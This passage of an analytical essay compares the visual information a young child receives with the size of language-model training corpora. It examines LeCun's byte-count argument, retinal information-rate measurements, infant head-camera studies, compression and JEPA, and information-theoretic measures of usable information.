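Suppose someone wants to estimate the average brightness of everything the child has seen. With n independent readings, the variance of the average (a measure of its likely error) is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single reading. Let r be the correlation between the readings from two successive frames, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall exactly together. In the simplest model, called first-order, each reading depends on earlier ones only through the reading just before it. The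 correlation between frames k steps apart is then r^k, and for a long recording the variance of the average becomes

(σ²/n) × (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + r)/(1 − r).

Setting this equal to the variance from independent readings gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n(1 − r)/(1 + r).

For r = 0.99, the fraction is 0.01/1.99, so 199 frames count as one independent reading. The reference child's 1.7 × 10^9 frames are therefore equivalent to about 9 × 10^6 independent readings, or one every 6.6 seconds. That is about seven times the number of photographs in ImageNet, compared with 1,350 times for the raw frame count.

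The result hardly depends on the frame rate. Keeping only every tenth frame leaves 1.7 × 10^8 frames, the same number as the fixations, but the correlation between neighbours falls to 0.99^10, or about 0.90. The formula again gives about 9 × 10^6. A faster camera would add frames but little information about the average.

The result depends heavily on r, and 0.99 is an assumption rather than a measurement. At r = 0.9 the effective number is 9 × 10^7, and at r = 0.999 it is 9 × 10^5, fewer than the number of photographs in ImageNet. The value of r also depends on which visual property is measured. Overall brightness may stay steady for minutes while the light at one point on the retina changes with every eye movement.

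The first-order model also assumes that similarity fades steadily with time. At r = 0.99, frames a minute apart would be practically unrelated, yet a child may see the same kitchen every morning for four years. Such repeats make the effective number smaller than the formula gives.

A more basic limit is that the formula measures how precisely someone can estimate an average, which is a different task from learning to recognise a cup. A learner would not necessarily learn as much from nine million effective frames as from nine million photographs. The formula treats similarity between frames purely as a loss, as does video compression, which saves space by storing mainly the changes from one frame to the next.

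### A few objects, seen very often

Children also see some things far more often than others. Clerkin and Smith (2022), in *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, studied 87 mealtimes in the homes of 14 infants, who wore head cameras and were nine months old on average. They took one image from every five seconds of video and checked the resulting 11,549 images for 89 categories of object whose names children learn early. A few categories were in view much of the time, while most were rare.

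The infants seldom heard the names of what they saw. For the 40 categories that Clerkin and Smith analysed in detail, an example came into view in 45 percent of mealtimes on average, but someone said the category's name in only 7 percent. In ImageNet, by contrast, every photograph has a label.

Even within a category, most of an infant's views were of the same few objects. Ramirez and colleagues used the same recordings to identify individual objects in eight categories, such as cups, spoons and chairs. On average, the most frequent object accounted for 48 percent of an infant's views of its category, and the top three for 78 percent. The most frequent table made up 75 percent of an infant's views of tables, while the most frequent chair made up 29 percent of views of chairs.

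Faces follow a similar pattern. Smith and Slone report that three people accounted for about 80 percent of the faces infants saw in their first year. The mix also changes as a child grows. Infants under three months had faces in view for more than 15 minutes of every hour, but by the first birthday this had fallen to about six minutes, and other people's hands had become more common. A four-year total combines these periods as if their content were the same.

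These studies support counting far fewer distinct objects than frames, but they aren't enough to estimate a total for the reference child. The object counts come from meals in the first year, and Ramirez and colleagues note that children's experience may become more diverse as their abilities grow.

### What many views of one object can teach

In experiments that Ramirez and colleagues review, infants of 6 to 12 months who heard a familiar name looked towards the right picture even when it showed an object they had never seen. This suggests that repeated views do teach infants something, because otherwise an infant who had mostly seen one cup should have trouble with any other.

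One possible reason is that a few seconds of continuous viewing can show how a cup's appearance changes when someone turns it, tips it or half covers it with a hand, which a single photograph can't. A child who has learned this about one cup may then recognise another more easily. Smith and Slone propose that learning a great deal about a few things prepares children to learn quickly about rare ones. By about age two, a child who sees one green tractor and hears its name can then recognise red and antique tractors.

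Experiments with newborn chicks give this idea some support. Smith and Slone describe work in which researchers raised chicks in chambers where the only visible object moved or rotated. The chicks learned to recognise it from new angles and could also recognise new objects, but only if the view had changed slowly and smoothly. The similarity between successive frames was therefore part of what made learning possible, even though it lowers the effective sample size. Smith and Slone caution that a chick's brain is very different from a child's. The experiments show that continuous views contain usable information, but not whether children use it in the same way.

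*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* reports that artificial networks also learned to recognise objects from similarly sparse surroundings, including networks that used the closeness of views in time as a teaching signal. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* found that a model could learn to recognise individual objects from different angles using only what toddlers looked at in 12 minutes of play. Toddlers also seem to choose helpful views. According to *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers' Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception*, they hold objects in ways that show them a narrow selection of angles suited to learning about shape.

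A large number of views is not enough by itself to produce object recognition. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks performed at chance after more than 100 hours with objects shown only as line drawings.

Ramirez and colleagues tested whether repetition helps when the number of images is fixed. They built pairs of small training sets, each set containing either 1,500 photographs of animal faces or 3,600 computer-generated pictures of objects. In one set of each pair, most images showed the same few individuals, as in the infants' recordings. In the other, every individual appeared in about the same number of images. They trained three kinds of network from scratch and tested them on individuals that had not appeared in training. In every case, the networks trained on the sets dominated by a few individuals did better.

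Neither the number of images nor the variety of individuals would have predicted this result, because the two sets in each pair had the same number of images and the more even set was more diverse. But the advantage was small, and the networks received a correct label with every image, unlike the infants at those mealtimes. The experiment also did not separate the effect of seeing a few individuals often from that of seeing them in varied views. Ramirez and colleagues say the next step is to control which objects infants see and then test whether they recognise new ones.

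## Counting bytes from the eye

Counting bytes avoids the need to decide where one view ends and the next begins. Multiplying the optic nerves' average data rate by a child's waking time gives a total that can be compared with the size of a text file. Yann LeCun has made this comparison in posts and talks since at least 2023. Over that time, the child's total in his comparison has gone from about 50 times that of the largest language models to nearly the same amount. Training corpora grew, but most of the change comes from a lower assumed rate per nerve fibre.

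### The calculation

The comparison has five inputs:

child's bytes = waking seconds × nerve fibres × bytes per fibre per second

model's bytes = tokens × bytes per token

The fibres, about a million from each eye, are the long outgrowths of ganglion cells in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. At LeCun's current rate of one byte per fibre per second, the reference child's total is

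(5.76 × 10^7) × (2 × 10^6) × 1 = 1.15 × 10^14 bytes.

That is 15 percent more than the reference corpus, a lead much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

Developers can count tokens and anatomists can count the fibres in the optic nerve, but the data rate per fibre is harder to establish because fibres carry spikes (brief electrical pulses), not bytes. Converting spikes to bytes requires an estimate of how much information the spikes carry about what the eye is looking at.

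### How a lead of fifty disappeared

In a LinkedIn post quoted by Business Today in December 2023, LeCun compared the visual data received by a two-year-old who is awake twelve hours a day with a typical training corpus. He estimated 6 × 10^14 bytes for the child and 2 × 10^13 for the corpus, "a factor of 30." In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard on 28 March 2024, LeCun (2024) changed the child's age to four and gave a factor of 50. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, his slides for a seminar at New York University on 10 September 2025, LeCun (2025) gave the child only slightly more data than the training corpus.

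| Input | December 2023 | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's age | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Waking seconds | 3.2 × 10^7 | 5.76 × 10^7 | 5.76 × 10^7 |
| Nerve fibres | 2 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^6 |
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Child's bytes | 6 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^14 |
| Tokens | 10^13 | 10^13 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model's bytes | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 | 0.9 × 10^14 |
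| Child's bytes divided by model's | about 30 | 58, given as 50 | 1.3 |

Between the two sets of slides, the ratio fell by a factor of 45, from 58 to 1.3. The lower rate per fibre accounts for a factor of 10, the larger corpus for 3, and the extra byte per token for 1.5. If LeCun had used one byte per fibre in 2024, the child would have led by a factor of about six, and if he had kept ten in 2025, by nearly thirteen.

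The growth of the corpus matches what developers disclosed over those years. The change in bytes per token may reflect how computers store tokens as numbers. Two bytes can represent 65,536 different tokens, which was enough for many older tokenizers, but a vocabulary of a hundred thousand needs a third byte. If so, LeCun counted the bytes in each token's ID number rather than in its text, which takes more bytes in English. He gives no source for the rate per fibre on either set of slides and doesn't explain why it fell from ten to one.

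Two of the earlier claims also no longer hold with the 2025 figures. The two-year-old has received about 6 × 10^13 bytes, which is less than the corpus. LeCun said in 2024 that a child overtakes a language model within 300 waking hours, but it now takes about 12,500 waking hours, or a little over three years.

He has kept to the lower figures since. At a conference in Paris in the summer of 2026, he put the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual input at roughly 10^14 bytes each, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

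The date of a retelling is a poor guide to the date of the argument, because clips of old interviews keep circulating. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, presents an interview shared on X as recent but does not say when it took place. In it, LeCun puts a typical training set at about 20 trillion tokens, below the 30 trillion on his September 2025 slide, so the interview may well be older than the slide. The argument's inputs are often a better clue to its date. The version from 2023 and early 2024 uses 20 megabytes a second and 10^13 tokens, while the later one uses 2 megabytes a second and 20 to 30 trillion tokens.

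### Where the rate per fibre comes from

One byte per fibre per second agrees with a well-known measurement in guinea pigs. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, placed retinas on an array of electrodes, showed them films, and recorded the spikes of individual ganglion cells. The films imitated the motion an eye meets in natural surroundings: its own jumps, its small drifts while resting on one spot, moving objects, and the flow of the scene as the animal moves.

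Each film lasted 20 to 27 seconds, and the retina saw it 60 to 100 times. The researchers divided the recordings into steps of five milliseconds and noted whether the cell had fired in each one. They then calculated two kinds of entropy, which is a measure of variety in bits. Total entropy is how much the cell's firing varies over the whole film. Noise entropy is how much its firing at one moment of the film varies from showing to showing. Since the film is the same every time, it can't explain the noise, and the information rate is what remains:

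information rate = total entropy − noise entropy.

If a cell responded identically to every showing of the film, it would have no noise entropy, and all the variety in its firing would be information about the film. If it fired at random, its noise entropy would equal its total entropy, and its information rate would be zero. The real cells were closer to random, with total entropy at 91 percent of the maximum possible at their average firing rate and noise entropy at 65 percent. The difference, 26 percent of the maximum, was information about the film.

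The average rates for seven types of cell ranged from 6 to 13 bits a second. To get from single cells to the whole nerve, Koch and colleagues estimated how many cells of each type a guinea pig has. For example, about 6,000 of the nerve's 100,000 fibres belong to "brisk-transient" cells, which respond in short bursts. At 13 bits a second each, they contribute 78,000 bits a second. About 30 percent of the fibres belong to types the researchers had not identified. They assumed 9 bits a second for each of these, the average for 18 unclassified cells they had recorded. The total was 875,000 bits a second, or 8.75 per fibre.

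A human retina has about a million ganglion cells, ten times as many as a guinea pig's. If each cell sends data at the same rate as a guinea pig's, one eye sends 8.75 million bits a second, which DOTmed, a trade site that reported the finding in 2006, rounds to 10 million. The unrounded figure is equivalent to about 1.1 bytes per fibre per second. The four-year total for both of the reference child's eyes is 1.26 × 10^14 bytes.

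The older rate of ten bytes a second is hard to reconcile with these measurements. Even without noise, the most active cells could each have carried only about 40 bits, or five bytes, a second at their average firing rate and with five-millisecond steps. The older figure may have come from mistaking the guinea pig's roughly nine bits for bytes and rounding up, but this is a guess.

The lower rate also has weaknesses. The calculation treats every cell as a separate channel, but neighbouring cells carry some of the same information, and Koch and colleagues say that an estimate of the net information has to allow for this. The calculation also assumes that the average cell is equally informative in guinea pigs and humans. Even within one animal, the rate varies. Milosavljevic, Storchi and colleagues found in *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve*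 (2018) that ganglion cells fire more in brighter light and so convey more information. A child outdoors at noon therefore probably receives more information per second than one in a dim bedroom, but the calculation gives both the same rate.

Leaving out the other senses makes little difference by comparison. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, reproduce 1980s estimates of 10^7 bits a second for vision, 10^6 for touch, 10^5 each for hearing and smell, and 10^3 for taste. By those figures, the other senses would add about 12 percent to the child's total. Xie and Alanwar consider such estimates accurate only to about a factor of ten, and no modern figure exists for touch as a whole.

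### Counting before and after the nerve

Where we count bits on the path from eye to brain affects the result far more than refining the rate per fibre does. *The restless brain*, an article on the brain's spontaneous activity, gives estimates for three points: the retina receives about 10^10 bits a second, 10^6 leave it, and only 10^4 reach layer IV of the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes arrive. The table applies these rates to the reference child and adds the figure from the guinea pig measurements.

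| Where the count falls | Bits a second | Bytes by age four | Compared with the reference corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving at the retina | 10^10 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 720 times as many |
| In the optic nerves, from Koch and colleagues | 1.75 × 10^7 | 1.26 × 10^14 | 1.3 times as many |
| Leaving the retina, from *The restless brain* | 10^6 | 7.2 × 10^12 | 1/14 |
| Reaching the visual cortex | 10^4 | 7.2 × 10^10 | 1/1,400 |

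The two estimates for the nerve differ by a factor of more than 17, so depending on which is used, the child has received either more data than the corpus contains or far less. The estimates for the retina and the cortex differ by a factor of a million.

Informal estimates often start from what the sense receptors pick up. One posted to an online forum puts a 30-year-old's total across all the senses at about 159 petabytes, or 1.59 × 10^17 bytes. Commenters replied that the sense organs discard nearly all of this before it reaches the brain, and that the optic nerves carry only 1 to 10 million bits a second. At 10 million bits a second, with 30 percent of the time spent asleep, thirty years of vision comes to about 0.83 petabytes, roughly 1/190 of the forum estimate.

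The receptor count measures how much light was available to the child's eyes. It becomes an error when someone presents it as what the brain received. LeCun has come close to the same mistake further along the visual pathway. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he described his 10^15 bytes as the information that had reached the child's visual cortex, though he had calculated it from the optic nerve. If the estimate of 10^4 bits a second is right, the cortex received about 14,000 times less than that.

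### How much each input matters

The next table starts from the calculation for the reference child and the reference corpus, where the ratio is 1.15, and changes one input at a time. Fourteen waking hours a day is the assumption attributed to Hart and Risley. Someone might count only one eye because both see nearly the same scene. The lowest rate per fibre, one bit a second, follows from the figure for the retina's output in *The restless brain*. The highest comes from *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, which cites 21 bits a second for one group of guinea pig cells. The same paper also cites two or three bits a second for rabbit cells responding to flashed spots. The token counts are those of Qwen3 and A.X K2, and the bytes per token range from LeCun's original figure to that for the OLMo 2 web pages.

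| Input | Value that favours the model | Value that favours the child | Child's bytes divided by model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking hours a day | 11 | 14 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Nerve fibres | 1 million | 2 million | 0.58 to 1.2 |
| Bytes per fibre per second | 0.125 | 2.6 | 0.14 to 3.0 |
| Tokens | 36 trillion | 8.2 trillion | 0.96 to 4.2 |
| Bytes per token | 5.7 | 2 | 0.67 to 1.9 |
| All five together | | | 0.035 to 24 |

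The rate per fibre matters most because its highest value is more than twenty times its lowest. The inputs most favourable to the model give it 28 times as much data as the child, and those most favourable to the child give the child 24 times as much as the model. Nobody has argued for either combination, but each value has some source or reason behind it. The old rate of ten bytes per fibre is outside the table's range and would give a ratio of 11.5 with everything else unchanged.

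The result also depends on the child's age, which the person making the comparison can choose freely. The child's total grows with every waking hour while the corpus stays the same size, so there is always some age at which the child has seen as much as a language model. That age is about three and a half with the reference inputs and nearly 28 at the lowest rate per fibre.

### Errors in retellings

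Multiplying the rate by 5.76 × 10^7 seconds is a quick way to check a retelling. Two megabytes a second gives about 10^14 bytes, and twenty gives about 10^15. The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI*, a report on a debate between LeCun and the physicist Adam Brown, combines the old rate of 20 megabytes a second with the new total of 10^14 bytes. It also gives the model's training data as 30 trillion words, while LeCun's slide has 30 trillion tokens.

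New publications also repeat old totals. In a September 2026 paper, Xie and Alanwar explain the guinea pig measurements and the resulting estimate of 10^7 bits a second for the human eye. Later in the same section, they cite LeCun's estimate that a child has taken in 10^15 bytes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets. At 10^7 bits a second per eye, the total for two eyes is about 1.4 × 10^14 bytes.

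Counting one eye instead of two can reverse the comparison. The blog post *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes LeCun as putting the optic nerve at about one megabyte and a large model's training data at 10^14 bytes. The post concludes that people can process vastly more data than any AI system. But at one megabyte a second, one optic nerve carries 5.8 × 10^13 bytes in four years, which is less than the model's training data, and two carry 1.15 × 10^14, which is only about 15% more.

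Even a first-hand source may contain errors. On his 2025 slide, LeCun says that reading the training text would take 450,000 years at twelve hours a day and 250 words a minute. At that rate, 2 × 10^13 words would take about 300,000 years; 450,000 is correct only for eight hours a day. In the 2023 post, he said that reading a model's training text would take 20,000 years, but at eight hours a day that is only enough time for about a trillion tokens, not the ten trillion he used in his byte count. The podcast transcript has "10 to 15 bytes" where he meant 10^15, though readers are unlikely to miss that error.

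### From the byte count to a conclusion about AI

LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that people acquire most of their knowledge by observing and interacting with the world, and that language carries too little information for a system to build a complete world model from it. He has a commercial interest in the question. According to The Next Web, he left Meta to start AMI, a company that develops models of the physical world and has raised a reported $1 billion.

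The byte count alone can't establish this. At least six other premises have to hold.

1. A byte from the eye and a byte of text offer comparable amounts to learn from. Lex Fridman objected that language is already compressed, and LeCun himself values video for being redundant.
2. Children get most of what they know from this visual signal, and not from other senses, from language or from structure that evolution built in. People born blind are an obvious test.
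3. Text doesn't contain the same knowledge in a form that a model could learn. A great deal of text describes what happens when someone drops a cup, though it may leave out what every writer takes for granted.
4. Human-level AI requires that knowledge. This depends partly on the definition. LeCun's examples of what machines lack are physical, such as clearing a dinner table or learning to drive in 20 hours. Brown, in the debate that The Decoder reports, pointed instead to models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems they had not seen in training.
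5. Neither a better learning method nor more text can make up for what is missing.
6. The systems in question learn only from text.

The ratio has fallen by a factor of 45, but the conclusion has stayed the same. In 2024, quantity could explain why the child understood more, since the child had received fifty times as much data. With equal totals, it no longer can. The argument now rests on the claim that visual data teaches things that text does not, and the strength of that claim does not depend on how many bytes the child received.

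A second argument, about efficiency, often appears alongside it. In the 2023 post that Business Today quotes, LeCun said that people and animals get smart with "vastly smaller amounts of training data" than current AI systems, and that a two-year-old has seen more data than a language model. The first statement fits if we count words, and the second fits if we count bytes. Because children have seen more data than language models when measured in bytes, someone who uses that unit consistently cannot also claim that children need less data.

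The sixth premise is now the most outdated. Many current models train on images and video as well as text, so a fair comparison has to count those bytes too. WebLI-100B, for example, contains 10^11 web images. At three bytes a pixel, an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for training, takes up about 150,000 bytes, so the whole collection comes to 1.5 × 10^16 bytes. That is about 130 times what the reference child's optic nerves have carried. Even the 5 billion images that remained after filtering come to 7.5 × 10^14 bytes, more than six times the child's total.

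Those ratios compare a model's raw input, pixels, with nerve signals that the retina has already reduced. If we counted raw input for both, we would use the 7.2 × 10^16 bytes that arrive at the child's retina, and the child would again have more data than the model, by a factor of nearly five.

LeCun's answer to this objection concerns how models learn from images more than how many images they receive. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called language models with added vision "hacks" because they had not been trained on video and did not understand everyday physics. Developers have since trained models on a great deal of video. In a more recent interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that cutting video into small squares, treating them like words and predicting the next frames doesn't work very well, because a scene contains too much unpredictable detail, such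 as what will come into view when a camera turns. He proposes training a model to predict an abstract summary of the scene that leaves such details out.

If he is right, a system could receive more visual data than any child and still fail to learn how objects behave, because it would be using the wrong method. Showing this would require comparing methods on the same data.

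## Discounting redundancy and noise

A child may learn nothing from a byte of visual data for two opposite reasons. The byte may be redundant, meaning the child could have predicted it from the rest of the signal, as when the wall behind a cup looks the same as it did a second ago. Or it may be noise, meaning the child couldn't have predicted it and it doesn't help predict anything else, such as the exact position of every fibre in the carpet. The total of 10^14 bytes includes both redundancy and noise.

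Koch and colleagues used "noise" more narrowly, to mean the variation in a cell's response to the same film, and subtracted it. But even without that variation, the cells of a child looking at a carpet would still send useless detail.

One way to correct for redundancy is to compress the child's data and the model's before comparing them, but this leaves most of the noise and may also remove something a learner needs.

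### What entropy removes and what it counts

Shannon entropy is the smallest average number of bits that can record what a random source produces. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is

H = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

Suppose a camera pixel can only be black or white. If it is always white, its entropy is zero, because there is nothing to record. If it is white nine times out of ten, at random, its entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits per reading. If it shows television static, black and white are equally likely and its entropy is one bit per reading, the most possible with two outcomes.

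A million raw readings take up a million bits in all three cases, but their entropies are 0, 470,000 and 1,000,000 bits. Entropy therefore discounts the unchanging pixel's readings entirely but counts the static in full, although nobody learns more from an hour of static than from a second of it.

The calculation also has to cover long enough stretches of data. A pixel that strictly alternates between black and white is white half the time, so each reading alone has an entropy of one bit. But the first reading determines all the others, so the whole sequence has an entropy of only one bit. A program that analyses single readings, or a few neighbouring frames, misses this kind of redundancy.

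### Compressing the text and the view

A language model can act as a compressor. If it assigns probability p to the token that comes next, a standard coding method can record that token in about log₂(1/p) bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The average number of bits per token is the model's loss, which training reduces. Researchers often state the loss in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

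Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + (N/N₀)^(−α) + (D/D₀)^(−β).

The last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, which leaves E as the minimum loss. For text, the constants come from earlier experiments with the Chinchilla model, and E is 1.69 nats, or 2.44 bits, per token. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on the reference corpus, would have a loss about 5 percent above that. At a loss of E, the corpus's 3 × 10^13 tokens compress to 9.1 × 10^12 bytes, about an eleventh of their size on disk.

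In 1951, Claude Shannon reached a similar figure for English without a language model. He had people guess a text letter by letter, and from their guesses he estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. At those rates, the corpus would compress to between 7.5 × 10^12 and 1.6 × 10^13 bytes.

Whoever decompresses the text also needs the model. Stored at two bytes each, 1.6 trillion parameters would add 3.2 × 10^12 bytes, increasing the total by about a third. Finzi and colleagues avoid most of this increase by encoding the training process instead of the finished parameters.

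The retina already does some compression. Many ganglion cells respond mainly to the difference between a spot and its surroundings, so an evenly lit wall produces little signal. The byte comparison is therefore between a partly compressed signal and uncompressed text. The child's total is slightly more than the corpus's before compression, and 13 times as much if we compress only the text.

That overstates the child's lead, because neighbouring cells send overlapping information, as do the two eyes. The lead would disappear if a perfect code could shrink the signal by a factor of 13, but we can't tell from the guinea pig measurements whether one could.

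Video codecs provide another estimate, because they compress video by removing much of the redundancy within and between frames. High-definition streaming commonly uses around 5 million bits a second, about 1/300 of the uncompressed rate. At the compressed rate, the reference child's waking hours amount to 3.6 × 10^13 bytes, or four times the compressed corpus.

A coarser picture gives a much smaller number. Finzi and colleagues also list constants for video in which another program has reduced each frame to a 16-by-16 grid of tokens. That program replaces each patch with the closest match from a fixed stock of patterns, which discards fine detail. The floor is 1.15 nats per token. If the same floor applies to everyday vision at 30 frames a second, the child's four years would compress to 9.2 × 10^10 bytes.

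| Form of the child's visual data | Form of the text | Child's bytes | Corpus's bytes | Child's divided by corpus's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve signal | Uncompressed | 1.15 × 10^14 | 10^14 | 1.15 |
| Nerve signal | Compressed by a language model | 1.15 × 10^14 | 9.1 × 10^12 | 13 |
| High-definition video, compressed by a codec | Compressed by a language model | 3.6 × 10^13 | 9.1 × 10^12 | 4 |
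| Coarse video tokens, compressed by a model | Compressed by a language model | 9.2 × 10^10 | 9.1 × 10^12 | 1/100 |

Even after both sides are compressed, which one has more data depends on how much visual detail the compressed video has to preserve. The text compression is lossless, so every letter can be recovered, whereas the codec and the video tokens are lossy. A fair match for lossy video might be a summary of the text, which would make the corpus far smaller too.

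Engineers set a codec's quality by what viewers notice, which is a poor guide to what a learner needs. Viewers complain if a carpet blurs, for example, so the codec uses bits to preserve its texture. The codec also compares only frames that are close together, so it encodes the same kitchen again on Tuesday that it encoded on Monday, whereas a language model uses regularities from its entire training corpus. Both faults make the codec's total bit count too high as a measure of what was new to the child. The camera's view also differs from the child's, because the eye sees sharply only near the centre of its gaze.

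Comparing words with words gives a more stable ratio. The same kind of model can compress both a child's transcripts and the corpus, and the ratio stays near a million unless one compresses far better than the other.

### Whether language is already compressed

Lex Fridman objected to the byte comparison on similar grounds when he interviewed LeCun on his podcast. He suggested that language holds more information than its size in bytes implies, because people have already compressed what they know into it. A text corpus might then contain enough information to build an understanding of the physical world, even if it has fewer bytes than a child takes in through vision.

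LeCun first replied that most knowledge isn't in language. When people build or grasp something, they imagine the results of their actions, which he argued has little to do with words. His example was picturing a water bottle rotated by 90 degrees. Later he pointed out that words can describe a trip from New York to Paris down to a certain level of detail, but can't specify the muscle movements needed to stand up from a chair.

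If no text contains the knowledge of how to stand up, a larger corpus won't supply it. How much physical knowledge text contains indirectly is an empirical question. The muscle movements are a better example of what text may lack than the bottle, because a writer can describe a bottle lying on its side.

About half an hour into the conversation, LeCun replied differently. He conceded that language might hold more information because it is compressed, but said that compression also makes it less redundant, and that self-supervised learning works less well on such data. A self-supervised model learns without labels by predicting hidden or future parts of its data from the rest, so more redundancy gives it more structure to find.

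The argument is sound in the extreme case of a file with no redundancy. Nothing in such a file helps to predict the next binary digit, because if a reader could guess digits with better than even odds, the file could be made shorter. For example, if a reader could guess each digit correctly nine times out of ten, a better code would save about half a bit per digit. A perfectly compressed file therefore looks like a series of coin tosses to anyone without the program that made it, and a model trained to predict it would learn nothing.

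Text is far less extreme. A letter takes up eight bits on disk, but a good model can predict all but about 0.7 of them, so about 90 percent of the file is redundant. Part of that redundancy comes from the storage format, since 26 letters and a space need fewer than five bits per character. The rest comes from spelling, grammar, common phrases and facts about the world, which are what language models learn. Text is "already compressed" only in Fridman's sense that a writer has reduced a scene to the few things worth mentioning.

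Redundancy can't fully explain what makes data good to learn from. A file with a million copies of the letter "a" is almost entirely redundant, but there is almost nothing to learn from it. And by LeCun's own account, self-supervised learning has had its greatest success with text, which is less redundant than video. On the same podcast, he said that his colleagues had spent about ten years training systems to predict the next frames of video or fill in missing parts of pictures. He called these attempts to learn good representations a "complete failure".

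He attributed this to noise. Text has a limited number of possible next words, so a model can assign a probability to each. Video has far too many possible next frames for this, and they differ mostly in details that no model could predict, such as the texture of a carpet. He said that language already leaves out much of this unpredictable detail.

### What JEPA discards

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It starts with two versions of an image or video, one complete and one with parts hidden or altered. A network called an encoder turns each version into a representation, which is a list of numbers that summarises the content. Another network, the predictor, estimates the complete version's representation from that of the altered one. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual representations, so the system doesn't have to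 reproduce pixels.

Without a safeguard, such a system learns to give every image the same representation, which makes every prediction right but the representations useless. Designers prevent this collapse in several ways. In lecture slides from 2024, LeCun recommended training the system to keep as much information as possible in the representations while keeping the prediction error low. These aims conflict, and the encoder can satisfy both only by keeping what is predictable and dropping the rest.

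On the podcast, he illustrated this with roadside trees on a windy day. A self-driving car doesn't need to know the path of each leaf and couldn't predict it anyway. A good encoder would register that leaves are moving and discard the details. He also described V-JEPA, a version for video, which hides the same region in every frame of a short clip, typically 16 frames long. A classifier given its representations could identify the action in a video. Preliminary results suggested that the system could also detect when a video was physically impossible, for instance because an object had vanished.

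LeCun's byte count includes the detail of every leaf and carpet fibre that the optic nerve transmits, whereas his training method, JEPA, succeeds by ignoring such detail. If he is right about how machines should learn from video, a good learner would discard a large part of the child's 10^14 bytes, so the total is a poor measure of how much the child could learn.

A defender of the byte count could reasonably answer that raw bytes still matter, because a learner has to see many leaves to find out that their movements are unpredictable. But the bytes would then measure how much a learner must take in rather than how much there is to learn. JEPA doesn't provide a replacement for the byte count either, because the designer largely chooses the size of its representations. A better count would need a definition of what a learner can use.

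### Three measures of usable information

Predictive information is what the past of a signal reveals about its future. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define it as the mutual information between the two, meaning the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If S(T) is the entropy of a stretch of length T, the predictive information between a past of length T and a future of length T′ is

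I_pred = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′).

Noise cancels out of this formula. If the signal is pure static with s bits of entropy per second, the past has sT bits, the future has sT′ bits, and the two together have s(T + T′), so the predictive information is zero. The same cancellation removes any part of the entropy that grows in proportion to time, as the earlier paper *Predictive Information* explains. An unchanging signal also scores zero, because all three entropies are zero.

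A child's byte total doubles when the waking hours double, but predictive information grows more slowly. Bialek and colleagues show that if a fixed number of parameters can describe the source, predictive information grows with the logarithm of the recording's length, by roughly half a bit per parameter each time the length doubles. A recording a thousand times as long then has about a thousand times the entropy but only about five more bits of predictive information per parameter. For sources that no fixed number of parameters can describe, predictive information grows faster, as a power of the length. In both cases its share of the total entropy tends to zero, so *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* concludes that most of the bits needed to encode a long recording are useless for prediction.

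Predictive information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, which no child or model has. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages. The messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans under Shannon's theory, because someone with enough computing power could decode them, but a reader who can't decode them learns nothing about the plans.

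Their measure, V-information, limits the observer to a chosen set of prediction methods, V. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average cost in bits at which any method in V can predict Y with no other information, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest cost when the method also receives X. The usable information that X provides about Y is the saving:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible method, this equals Shannon's mutual information. If V is smaller, the amount depends on the observer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) illustrates this with an observer limited to linear predictors, which can only add up weighted inputs. Data may completely determine the answer and still be of little use to such an observer if the relationship is too complicated for a weighted sum.

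A toy example shows how the measures differ. Four sources each produce a thousand binary digits, and the question is how much the first 500 reveal about the last 500. The last source is the kind of generator used in encryption. It expands a secret key of 128 random digits into a thousand. The limited observer in the last column can run any method that finishes in a reasonable time.

| Source | Entropy of all 1,000 digits (bits) | Predictive information (bits) | V-information for a limited observer (bits) |
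|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates, starting at random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats the previous digit nine times in ten | 470 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Encryption generator with a 128-digit key | 128 | 128 | About 0 |

Someone with unlimited computing power could try every key against the first half of the generator's output, find the right one and predict the second half exactly. For anyone else, the output is in practice indistinguishable from random bits.

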